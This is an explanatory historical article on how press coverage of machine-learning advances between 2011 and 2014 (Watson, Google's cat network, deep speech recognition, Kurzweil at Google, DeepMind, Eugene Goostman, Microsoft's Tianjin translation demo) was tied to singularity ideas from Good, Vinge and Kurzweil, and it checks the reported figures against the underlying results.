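# How machine-learning progress came to be linked with a technological singularity in the early 2010s

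## The singularity idea and machine learning before 2011

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and nobody can foresee the future. Between 2011 and early 2015, journalists and technology executives repeatedly connected this idea with advances in machine learning, the building of programs that improve by finding patterns in data instead of following handwritten rules. The idea was by then about half a century old. Different people had proposed different versions of it for different reasons, and treating these as one idea has caused a good deal of later confusion.

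### Three ideas with one name

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of them and comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers mostly say "superintelligence". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

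The argument depends on someone building a first ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 the engineer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

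Good did not work out how large each improvement would be, but whether machines that "could design even better machines" would lead to an explosion depends on it. Suppose that each machine designs a successor twice as capable in half the time, and that the first redesign takes a year. The redesigns then take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so an unlimited number of them would take two years in total. Now suppose instead that the gains shrink, to 10% for the first redesign, 5% for the next, then 2.5% and so on. Even after an unlimited number of redesigns, the machines would be only about 21% better than the first one.

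Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The worry about loss of control, meaning that people might no longer be able to direct or stop a powerful AI system, has therefore been part of the explosion argument from the start.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, was concerned with what anyone could know in advance about a technological singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared our position to that of animals, which cannot grasp what humans do. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into the problem, because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in something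 they could not imagine. Vinge also quoted a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only some of this is AI research in the usual sense. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early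 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up".

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life can never go back to what it was. He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

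The name does not quite fit the mathematics. Kurzweil's example of a true singularity is the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. An exponential such as 2ᵗ has a finite value at every date, and Kurzweil concedes that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large" and only look like a break to people with unaided brains. An exponential curve also has no special point, since the place where it seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the graph, so the curve alone cannot supply a date for the singularity. In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil gave the date as 2045, the year in which he expected newly created machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, has asked why that level should mark the event, and why the changes he expects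 in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough.

Kurzweil's other well-known date is 2029, his prediction for human-level AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The book predicts that both the hardware and the software for it will arrive by the end of the 2020s. The exact year appears in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives the stake as $20,000.

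Any of these ideas could be true while the other two are false. If chips stopped improving but a program found ways to rewrite itself on existing chips, there would be an intelligence explosion without an exponential trend, and people might foresee the result in broad outline if Good's condition about control held. If a brain implant made a few people far cleverer than anyone has ever been, Vinge's limit to prediction would apply even though no machine had redesigned itself and no trend had continued. If computing power doubled every year for decades but nobody found out how to program human-level AI, Kurzweil's curve would hold without an intelligence explosion.

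The trend conflicts with the limit to prediction, because a growth law that holds for forty years is a forecasting tool and Vinge claims that such tools stop working. Kurzweil compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which an outside observer cannot see, but argued that people can still reason about the far side, as physicists do about black holes. Futurists had argued over this before. An e-mail discussion between Vinge and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) opened with the question of whether humans could understand "posthumans" at all.

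These ideas overlap much more in the original texts. Vinge quoted Good's argument at length and took his dates from a hardware trend. Kurzweil expected machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles. He also quoted Good, but ended the quotation just before the words about control. Separating the ideas still matters when judging a particular advance. A better speech recogniser is a point on Kurzweil's curve almost by definition. It supports Good's argument only if the same methods help machines to design machines, and it has very little to do with whether the future is predictable.

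### How a machine learns from examples

The techniques in the news after 2011 were mostly neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on a single number. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the network has learned.

Take a program that has to tell a spoken "yes" from a spoken "no". To keep it small, let it consist of one unit and describe each recording by two numbers: how much hiss there is at the end (the *s* in "yes") and how much hum at the start (the *n* in "no"). The unit computes

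s = (weight for hiss × hiss) + (weight for hum × hum)

and turns s into an output between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An output above 0.5 counts as "yes". Both weights start at 0.1, which amounts to knowing nothing.

The first recording is a "yes", with hiss 0.9 and hum 0.2. The output is 0.53 and should have been 1, so the error is 0.47. The program changes each weight by the error times the corresponding input, which raises the weight for hiss a lot, to 0.53, and the weight for hum only a little, to 0.19. The second recording is a "no", with hiss 0.1 and hum 0.8. The output is 0.55 and should have been 0, so the weight for hiss falls slightly, to about 0.47, and the weight for hum falls much more, to about −0.25. If the program processes the same two recordings again, it gives 0.59 for the "yes" and 0.46 for the "no". Both answers are right, because the program has learned to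 associate hiss with "yes" and hum with "no" without being given that rule.

Real speech varies much more, because people talk at different speeds, in different accents and over background noise, and no engineer can pick two measurements that are enough to classify it. So researchers feed in many measurements of the sound and put layers of units between the input and the output. The training procedure works backwards from the error at the output to estimate how much each weight in each layer contributed to it. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many such layers, each turning the output of the previous layer into more abstract features. In a speech network, the early layers might respond to short bursts of sound at a certain pitch, later ones to a hiss or a vowel, and the final layer to a whole word.

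An error rate is the share of a trained system's answers that are wrong. The test has to use recordings the system was not trained on, since otherwise it could score well by memorising. If it misidentifies 7 of 100 new recordings, the error rate is 7%. If the task is to tell apart two equally common words, blind guessing would give an error rate of 50%. For continuous speech, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript reads "the cat sat on a big mat", one word is wrong and one is added, so the word error rate is two out of six, or 33%.

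A fall in the error rate from 30% to 20% is both a drop of ten percentage points and a cut of one third, and announcements tend to give whichever sounds larger. The error rate also doesn't measure understanding, since a system could get every word right without knowing what a cat is.

Good would have recognised most of this. He assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural net, which would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, by changing the strength of its synapses. His rule for changing them was cruder than the one above. A connection that the net had used successfully would have a small chance of moving up one step in strength, and an unused one would have a small chance of moving down.

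Good also wrote about machine translation, a subject that the singularity stories of the 2010s would return to. Good (1962) held that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation became possible, because such translation requires a deep analysis of meaning. By 1965 he thought that an ultraintelligent machine would have to translate languages, but that a neural net might pick up meaning through training, so its builders need not solve every problem of semantics first. It was therefore already an open question in the 1960s, long before any machine translated well, whether one could do so without the rest of intelligence.

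### People and press already in place

By the late 2000s, there were organizations dedicated to the idea of a singularity. From 2006, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit, ran conferences called the Singularity Summit. In the summer of 2009, Singularity University began teaching courses meant to prepare a "cadre" of people to shape the coming technologies and help society cope with them.

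Academic AI researchers had mostly avoided the idea, but some now felt they had to respond. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's published terms of reference for the panel cite Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. The 25 members included the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. Most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of gene splicing in 1975.

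Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They noted that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, and that the sense of urgency came from non-experts. Some members still wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and the group advised telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

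At least one panel member disagreed with the collective view. David McAllester, who had chaired the panel's focus group on pace and control, told a theoretical computer science blogger that the singularity might come in the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually, according to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). The same post likened the press coverage of the panel to bad science fiction.

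John Markoff's front-page New York Times story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), came out on 25 July, before the panel's interim report. Its headline was stronger than the article. Markoff explained Good, Vinge and Kurzweil briefly and fairly, and reported that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. Their more immediate concerns were jobs, criminals with AI tools and robots that can kill on their own. Horvitz compared the technologists' hopes to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven.

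Markoff's story opened with a robot that plugs itself in to recharge, computer viruses that nobody can stop, and Predator drones. The words "machine learning" appear only once, in Mitchell's job title. The story put the singularity on the front page of a leading newspaper in 2009 without citing any advance in machine learning.

A book on the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012) with a comment by the researcher Itamar Arel, who read the report as a record of disappointment. Arel thought a conceptual breakthrough might still come before long, most likely inspired by brain science, and he gave "deep machine learning" as an example of a field that had already drawn on brain science.

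Writers who link an advance to the singularity may be treating it as a sign that the singularity is near. Kurzweil did this with chess when he recalled that the world champion Garry Kasparov had scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Vinge encouraged the habit by listing symptoms to watch for, such as automation reaching higher and higher-level jobs. Such claims state or imply a date, so they can turn out wrong. But writers may also use "singularity" simply as a name for wherever progress leads, much as the founders of Singularity University did when they used the word for a summer course. Used this way, the word makes no prediction that could be checked, and an editor can put it in the headline of a story about almost any clever machine.

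## How news stories joined machine-learning advances to the singularity

### Watson and Time's "2045" cover

On 14 January 2011, the computer system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The contest aired from 14 to 16 February. Contestants on the show are given an answer as a clue and must supply the question, and the clues are full of puns and allusions. *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011) gave the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

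Watson was only partly a machine-learning system. NSF's *Building Watson*, which announced a lecture by the project's leader, David Ferrucci, lists machine learning as one of five ingredients, along with language processing, document search, knowledge representation and massively parallel computing. Watson gathered many possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and used weights learned from old quiz questions to estimate its confidence in them. The novelist Richard Powers (2011) put its text collection at 200 million pages. Watson's speed depended heavily on its hardware. Dow (2011) recalled in *A Hardware & Software Overview*, a set of IBM slides, that an early version on a single processor needed two hours for one question. The finished machine had 2,880 processor cores, and two hours of work divided evenly among them comes to two and a half seconds.

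Speed at the buzzer accounts for some of Watson's margin. Players may buzz only after a light comes on, and buzzing too early locks them out for about a quarter of a second. Jennings and Rutter tried to anticipate the light, while Watson waited for it but could press the button within 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. In the second round, it buzzed in first on 24 of 30 clues. The dollar totals therefore overstate how much better it was at answering. Watson could also make bad errors, as when it answered "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports under the heading "U.S. Cities". It gave the heading little weight because, in the data, such headings were often a poor guide to the kind of answer wanted.

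In *Building Watson* (2010), Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, who built the system, expected it to help professionals make decisions in fields such as health care, legal compliance and customer support. Markoff reported IBM's plans for a physician's assistant, and wrote that the company saw Watson's win as a step towards machines that would understand people and "perhaps inevitably, replace some of them". His article does not contain the word "singularity". It opens with Jennings's joke on his last answer screen, a line from *The Simpsons* welcoming "our new computer overlords", and ends with Ferrucci's reply to people who kept asking whether Watson was HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said that the model was the helpful computer in *Star Trek*.

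The singularity entered the news separately, on 10 February, four days before the first broadcast of Watson's Jeopardy! match. That day Time appeared with the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" and the claim that "we're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge". Lev Grossman's article profiled Kurzweil and his movement. It began, as the Foresight Institute noted, with Kurzweil's appearance on a television game show in 1965, and it called the singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". The argument relied on Kurzweil's exponential curves, especially those for computing power. Grossman mentioned the upcoming match only in passing. He did not claim that Watson had general intelligence, but he counted it among the small steps by which such intelligence might arrive.

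Other outlets treated the cover as news. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) came out the same day. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* pointed out that all four regional editions of Time carried the same cover, and called it the idea's most mainstream endorsement yet. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* was friendly too, though its writer jokingly wondered whether an idea that reaches the cover of Time has passed its peak.

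Time's cover story and Watson's quiz-show appearance came in the same fortnight, and commentators connected them. Jewish Journal (2011) said that Time seemed to see Watson as "a sign of the human end times", a much stronger claim than Grossman had made. In three sentences, the financial writer Andrew Tobias moved from HAL to Watson's victory to the question of where we would be in 2045. A Slashdot user called NicknamesAreStupid (2011), in *Watson Wins Jeopardy Contest*, extrapolated from the hardware instead, predicting that in thirty years it would fit in a pocket and cost $19.99. The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil's own website, filed a PBS NewsHour report on Watson under "Ray Kurzweil in the Press" on the day of the first broadcast, so at least one news programme seems to have made the connection too.

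Some writers mentioned the singularity only to reject it. A contributor to Science 2.0 thought Watson would revolutionise medicine, but did not expect to upload himself to a machine by 2045. *In the Year 9595*, a column in Scientific American, described an exchange with Ferrucci, who was asked whether Watson knew that it had won and said yes, because he had told it so. The column then turned to the Singularity Summit of October 2011, and argued that a program that can report its victory is still far from one that feels triumphant.

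### The network that found cats

In June 2012 a team from Google and Stanford University presented a neural network that had learned to respond to cats without being told which pictures contained one. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network computed a set of features for each frame and tried to rebuild the frame from them alone. Training reduced the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original, so it needed no labels. It also penalised activity among the features, so that the network would describe each frame with only a few of them. The network had a billion adjustable weights and trained for three days on 1,000 machines.

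The researchers then looked for a unit that reacted to cats. They ran 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures through the network, tried 20 cut-off levels for each unit's output, and kept the unit that sorted the pictures best. It was right 74.8% of the time. A program that always answered "not a cat" would have scored 64.8%, and the best unit in the untrained network scored 66.0%, so the effect is real but modest. For human faces, the best unit reached 81.7%. When the team removed every frame with a detectable face from the training set and retrained the network, that figure fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the network had learned faces from the videos. But the researchers needed labelled pictures to find the face and cat units, and people chose the units' names.

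Most reports quoted a number from a separate test, in which the team trained the network with labels this time, to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into about 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, against 9.3% for the best earlier system, a relative improvement of 70%. A version that skipped the unlabelled stage still got 13.6%. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore came from ordinary training with labels on a very large network, and one third from the training without labels that made the news. These shares are approximate because different groups split the photographs differently.

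Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, told New York Times readers that the network "taught itself to recognize cats". (The 16,000 were processor cores, in 1,000 computers.) Jeff Dean of Google told him that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat". Andrew Ng of Stanford, who led the project with Dean, was more guarded. He called the comparison between the network's numbers and the brain's synapses "frankly awful", and his gut feeling was that researchers did not yet have the right algorithm and could not simply scale up the current ones. The boldest forecast in the article was from David Bader of Georgia Tech, who was not involved in the project. He thought that a model the size of the full human visual cortex might be within reach before 2020. The researchers estimated that this cortex was a million times the size of their network.

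Neither Markoff nor Google mentioned the singularity. In a post on Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) compared the network to a very small "newborn brain", but the benefits they promised were better speech recognition and better everyday tools. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs (2012) still linked Markoff's story to the singularity. The day after it appeared online, he complained that technologists and journalists loved to sell "the-Singularity-is-coming stories", even when they left the word out, and that they relied on readers being too awed to ask what "taught itself" meant. He suggested saying instead that image-recognition software had worked much better than its programmers expected.

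Jacobs had a point about the verb, since the team chose the training data, the error to minimise and the test that identified the cat unit. But his paraphrase leaves out that the cat unit developed without labels, which image-recognition software normally learned from. Labels were used only in the test.

Science 2.0's *Are we on the road to uploading our brains to computers* (2012) printed the network's blurry picture of a cat over the caption "The cat that started the singularity?" Anyone who saw only the picture and caption would have got the wrong impression of the article, which argued that believers in the singularity overstated what computers would do and understated the complexity of the brain. It calculated that matching the visual cortex at the same rate would take 1.6 billion processors, and added that a child can recognise a cartoon cat while the network could not.

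### Deep learning on the front page

Five months later, the New York Times put deep learning on its front page. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and drug discovery. A Swiss program had correctly identified 99.46% of the images in a test of German traffic signs. The best of 32 human participants scored 99.22% and the average was 98.84%, so the program made fewer than half as many mistakes as the average participant. Students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had won a contest to predict which molecules might make effective drugs, although they entered late and built in no knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Markoff also described a lecture in Tianjin, China, where Microsoft software translated the speaker's words into Mandarin as he talked.

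Markoff set these results against the field's record. Some computer scientists in the 1960s had thought that working AI was ten years away, and a wave of AI companies had collapsed in the 1980s, leading to what people called the "A.I. winter". He raised the worry that robots would replace workers, but the word "singularity" does not appear in the article. He clearly knew the idea from his own front-page story in 2009, and seems not to have thought that these results called for mentioning it.

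Hinton told Markoff that deep learning "scales beautifully", so researchers only had to keep making the networks bigger and faster to improve them. Ng had told Markoff in June that he doubted this. If Hinton was right, every improvement in computer chips would improve machine perception, which is very nearly the link between hardware and intelligence that Kurzweil's forecast depends on. But Hinton was talking about pattern recognition, and success there might not carry over to reasoning or language. The psychologist Gary Marcus soon replied to the article that deep learning was only one part of what an intelligent machine would need.

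### Google hires Kurzweil

In December 2012 Kurzweil announced that he was joining Google as a director of engineering, to work on "new projects involving machine learning and language processing". Although he had no new result to present, the announcement prompted the period's most explicit links between machine learning and the singularity, because readers already associated him with the idea. PhoneArena headlined its story *Ray Kurzweil joins Google, the Singularity really must be close*. The writer guessed that Kurzweil would work on the neural network behind Android's voice recognition, and joked that his arrival brought everyone closer to Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

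Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Joins Google As Director of Engineering* quoted the job description and remarked that it sounded like another way to say "quickening the singularity". One reader replied that the job description was reasonably plain English and that the singularity phrase was "pretentious gibberish". A second called the singularity a substitute for religion and argued that adding computing power brings diminishing returns on hard problems. A third answered that machine vision and voice recognition had become commonplace, that computers kept winning at more games, and that the original goals of AI research were being met one after another. The second reader replied that these were isolated tricks, not steps towards general intelligence. Nothing in the news item could have settled their disagreement over how much progress on narrow tasks matters.

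The joke spread in the new year. Heller (2013), in *Roadmap for creating Singooglarity?*, suggested that Kurzweil's books might serve as roadmaps for "super-intelligent Google services", and ended by listing several of his critics. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil was hostile in mathbabe's *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), where she described ties between Google's founders and the Singularity Institute and asked what follows when people who believe in the singularity also control a powerful company. She said that whether the singularity would ever happen was irrelevant for her purposes, since her question was about executives' beliefs. Kurzweil's appointment was evidence of those beliefs, but weaker than she supposed. A commenter pointed out that he was *a* director of engineering, not *the* director, and had many vice-presidents above him.

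Another of O'Neil's readers offered a better analysis than most of the professional coverage. He objected that she had conflated the positions of Kurzweil, Vinge and the Singularity Institute, whose head thought the singularity probable but possibly disastrous. He added that someone who believes, as Kurzweil did, that the singularity will arrive on a fixed schedule has little reason to join a company to bring it about.

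MIT Technology Review's long feature on deep learning, published in April 2013, also opens with Kurzweil, at a July 2012 meeting with Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Kurzweil wanted to found a company to build a truly intelligent computer, but Page told him that an independent company would struggle to get the data and computing power it needed. The feature then describes Google's cat network, a reduction of up to 25% in Android's speech-recognition errors, and the contest that Hinton's students had won. It never uses the word "singularity". The writer expected that machines everyone agrees can think would arrive only after years or decades, "if ever", and included an objection from the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins that deep learning ignored time. Hawkins said that people learn from sequences, and that the motion is what matters in a funny cat video.

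An error in the feature also made the cat result look more impressive. Its writer reported that the system had correctly categorised objects in the YouTube images 16% of the time, but that was its score on ImageNet, after the team had trained the network with labels. The error implied that the network could sort YouTube stills into 22,000 categories without any labelled training.

Kurzweil's own plans had less to do with deep learning than his place in the opening paragraphs suggests. He wanted to represent the meaning of sentences in a kind of graph, drawing on Google's catalogue of some 700 million people, places and other topics and using deep learning to help with ambiguous cases. He did not think he would ever finish the project of natural-language understanding, even though he had made a public bet on 2029. His appointment is evidence of what Google's managers found promising, but it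 cannot show that a speech recogniser with a quarter fewer errors is any nearer to general intelligence.

### DeepMind and the films of 2014

Google bought DeepMind, a small London company, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more. A month earlier, DeepMind had shown that one program could learn to play seven Atari video games from only the screen images and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of them and an expert human player at three. This result was more relevant than most of those in the headlines because the same program learned different games without being redesigned. But much of the coverage concerned the price and a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that DeepMind's founders had made Google agree to an ethics board for AI. The condition suggested that people who knew the technology expected it to become dangerous. The *Huffington Post* ran a headline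 about the board saving humanity from extinction. This worry about losing control of AI does not depend on Kurzweil's dates or on the future being unforeseeable.

Two films gave reporters a way to illustrate such stories. In Spike Jonze's *Her*, released at the end of 2013, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. It learns so quickly that it outgrows him, and it leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere people cannot follow. This is close to Vinge's idea, since the audience never finds out where they go. In a review of the film, Kurzweil predicted that an operating system like this would exist in 2029, his usual date for human-level AI. *Transcendence* followed in April 2014, with Johnny Depp as a dying AI researcher whose colleagues copy his mind into a computer. Early in the film, he refers to the singularity by name in a lecture. In May, Stephen Hawking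 and three other scientists opened a newspaper article about the risks of AI by mentioning the film.

News stories had been using films to make this link since Watson. When the cat network was in the news, The Week's *Did Google just give birth to artificial intelligence?* opened by joking that Google had apparently never heard of Skynet, and described the network as "ultra-intelligent". The Escapist's *Skynet Surfs For Cat Pics* said that Google had moved humanity "significantly closer to extinction", then that the machine preferred kittens. These claims weren't meant literally, but they still suggested a different kind of story from Kurzweil's. HAL and Skynet are machines that turn on their makers, while Time's cover presented a future in which people merge with machines and live for ever. A reader who saw both in the same month could easily have taken them for one prediction.

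### The chatbot that "passed" the Turing test

On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. The winner was a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. After five-minute typed conversations, 10 of the 30 judges took it for a human, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. News organisations around the world repeated the claim, and some called the program a supercomputer.

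The claim was discredited within days. The 30% pass mark came from Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He did not propose this as the standard for intelligence. The character was also a clever choice, because judges will forgive a foreign child's bad grammar and lack of knowledge. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it guessed three. The program relied mostly on prepared replies and conversational tricks, and had almost nothing to do with the machine-learning advances of the preceding three years.

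Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test connected the university's announcement about the test to the singularity. If a machine had really passed, his forecast would have come true fifteen years early, but he said that it had not. The rules of his bet are much stricter than Reading's. Each judge questions each candidate for two hours, and the computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.

People can at least check milestones. Anyone could talk to Eugene Goostman, and anyone can read that the cat unit was ten percentage points more accurate than answering "no" every time. Whether such tasks represent intelligence in general remains an open question, and the systems' developers were mostly more careful about it than the people who wrote about the systems. The table lists the result behind each episode and the people who linked it to the singularity or a related idea.

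| Episode | Result | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, February 2011 | Won Jeopardy! with $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | Commentators, such as Tobias; neither Markoff nor Ferrucci |
| Time's "2045" cover, February 2011 | No new result; Kurzweil's curves | Grossman and his editors, through Kurzweil |
| Google's cat network, June 2012 | 74.8% on cat faces (64.8% by always answering "no"); 15.8% on ImageNet | A caption at Science 2.0; Jacobs, as a complaint |
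| Markoff's front-page article, November 2012 | 99.46% on traffic signs (human average 98.84%) | Nobody in the article |
| Kurzweil's hiring, December 2012 | None | Headline writers and posters at PhoneArena and Slashdot; Heller; O'Neil, as a critic |
| MIT Technology Review feature, April 2013 | Up to 25% fewer speech errors on Android | Nobody outright; it opens with Kurzweil |
| DeepMind purchase, January 2014 | Seven Atari games learned, three above expert level | Reporters, through the ethics board, and about extinction |
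| *Her* and *Transcendence*, 2013–14 | Fiction | The makers of *Transcendence*; Kurzweil, in his review of *Her* |
| Eugene Goostman, June 2014 | Fooled 10 of 30 judges | Indirect, through Kurzweil's bet on the same test; he rejected the claim |

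## The speech translation demonstrations of 2012 and 2014

The lecture in Tianjin that Markoff described in his front-page article took place on 25 October 2012, at Microsoft Research Asia's annual computing conference. Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft's research laboratories, spoke to about 2,000 people, mostly Chinese students. Near the end of his talk he said eight sentences in English, pausing after each, and a few seconds later a computer spoke each one in Mandarin in an imitation of his voice. The students cheered, and Microsoft later quoted Rashid recalling gasps from the front rows. In May 2014 the company showed Skype Translator, which did much the same for a conversation between two people.

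Each system was a chain of separate programs. The large gain from deep learning was in the first program, which turned sound into text. To anyone watching, though, both systems seemed to understand language, which many people expect of a truly intelligent machine.

### How the Tianjin system worked

Two weeks after the lecture, Rashid described the stages in *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, starting with speech recognition. Early recognisers compared the waveform of a spoken word with stored waveforms, and failed because no two people say a word in quite the same way. From the late 1970s, researchers used hidden Markov models instead. These models treat speech as a series of states, each a small piece of a sound, and contain the probabilities of staying in a state or moving to the next. Because the time spent in each state can vary,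 the same model can fit fast and slow speakers.

A recogniser of this kind also needs a way to judge how well each state fits a given slice of the recording. For decades, recognisers used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the typical sound of each state as a blend of bell curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), writing for research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, explained that the new systems kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the mixture model with a deep neural network. The network takes in several neighbouring slices of sound at once and gives a probability for each of several thousand states. The recogniser then looks for the words that best fit both these probabilities and a language model, which records how often words follow one another. The old system supplied the labels for training the new one by marking which state each slice of the training recordings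 belonged to.

Microsoft's tests on Switchboard, a standard benchmark for transcribing conversation, show that most of the neural network's gain over the old system came from its extra layers. The old system had a word error rate of 27.4%. A neural network with one very large hidden layer had a rate of 29.4%, or 25.7% when it could also use the neighbouring slices. A network with about the same number of weights, arranged in seven hidden layers, reached 19.6%, and further refinements lowered this to 18.5%. A system of the old type needed nearly seven times as much recorded speech to do equally well.

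The next two stages turned the English text into Chinese. Rashid said the first, "the easy part", found the Chinese equivalents of his words, and the second put them into an order that suits Chinese. Both used statistical machine translation, which chooses and orders phrases by probabilities learned from existing human translations.

Take the sentence "I went to the bank yesterday", with probabilities invented for the example. Suppose that in a large collection of translated texts, "bank" corresponds to *yínháng*, a place that keeps money, 70% of the time and to *hé'àn*, the side of a river, 20% of the time. Chinese speakers put "yesterday" before the verb, so a program that has counted word sequences in Chinese texts might give that order a probability of 0.3 and the English order only 0.01. The program multiplies the numbers for each combination:

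| Word for "bank" | "I yesterday went" | "I went yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| *yínháng* (0.7) | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| *hé'àn* (0.2) | 0.06 | 0.002 |

It picks the combination with the highest score, which is also the right translation. The counts from Chinese texts can also correct the choice of word. In "he fished from the bank", *yínháng* is still the more common translation of "bank", but if it has a probability of 0.001 next to the Chinese word for fishing and *hé'àn* has 0.1, the scores are 0.0007 and 0.02, so the program picks *hé'àn* (riverbank). It has no information about banks beyond these counts. Working systems handle whole phrases and combine many more scores, but they mostly use nearby words, so a mention of fishing two sentences earlier does not help.

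Around the time Singularity University was founded, a computer-science graduate student's KQED article, *Singularities Surround Us*, called the statistical approach less ambitious but far more successful than the handwritten rules it replaced.

In the last stage, a speech synthesiser read out the Chinese text. Microsoft had built it from a few hours of recordings of a native Chinese speaker and about an hour of Rashid's earlier speeches in English. This stage did not affect the translation's accuracy, but it probably contributed a good deal to the applause. Owano (2012), in *Microsoft wins applause for tone-preserving translation*, focused mainly on the voice and recalled that Microsoft's Craig Mundie had shown a talking head with the same ability earlier that year.

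Microsoft's *Breakthroughs in Translating Speech from our Research Teams* (2012) assigns credit as Rashid did: deep neural networks had improved the recognition, while the translation came from the existing Microsoft Translator, which engineers had customised for the content of his speech. Other descriptions blurred this distinction. Stone's caption to *Speech Recognition Breakthrough for the Spoken, Translated Word (short)*, on Microsoft's own website, claimed fewer errors in "spoken as well as written translation". IT Pro's *Microsoft demos real-time language translation* named the core technology as "Deep Neural Net (DNN) translation". GeekWire reported that the translation remained "far from perfect", a phrase Rashid had used about the recogniser. Readers of any of these would have thought that a neural network had learned to translate, which researchers achieved a few years later with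 neural machine translation.

### One word in seven

Rashid wrote that the new method had cut the word error rate by over 30%, from one word in four or five to one word in seven or eight. The percentage does not match the other figures very well. The table gives the relative reduction for each combination of those figures.

| Before | After: one in 7 (14.3%) | After: one in 8 (12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
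| One in 4 (25%) | 43% | 50% |
| One in 5 (20%) | 29% | 38% |

Only one of the four is close to 30%, and going from one error in 4.5 words to one in 7.5, the middle of each range, is a 40% reduction. A 30% cut from error rates of 20–25% leaves 14–17.5%. Language Magazine's *Rashid Demonstrates Interpretation* printed "about 14-18%" next to Rashid's words about one in seven or eight, but 17.5% is closer to one word in six.

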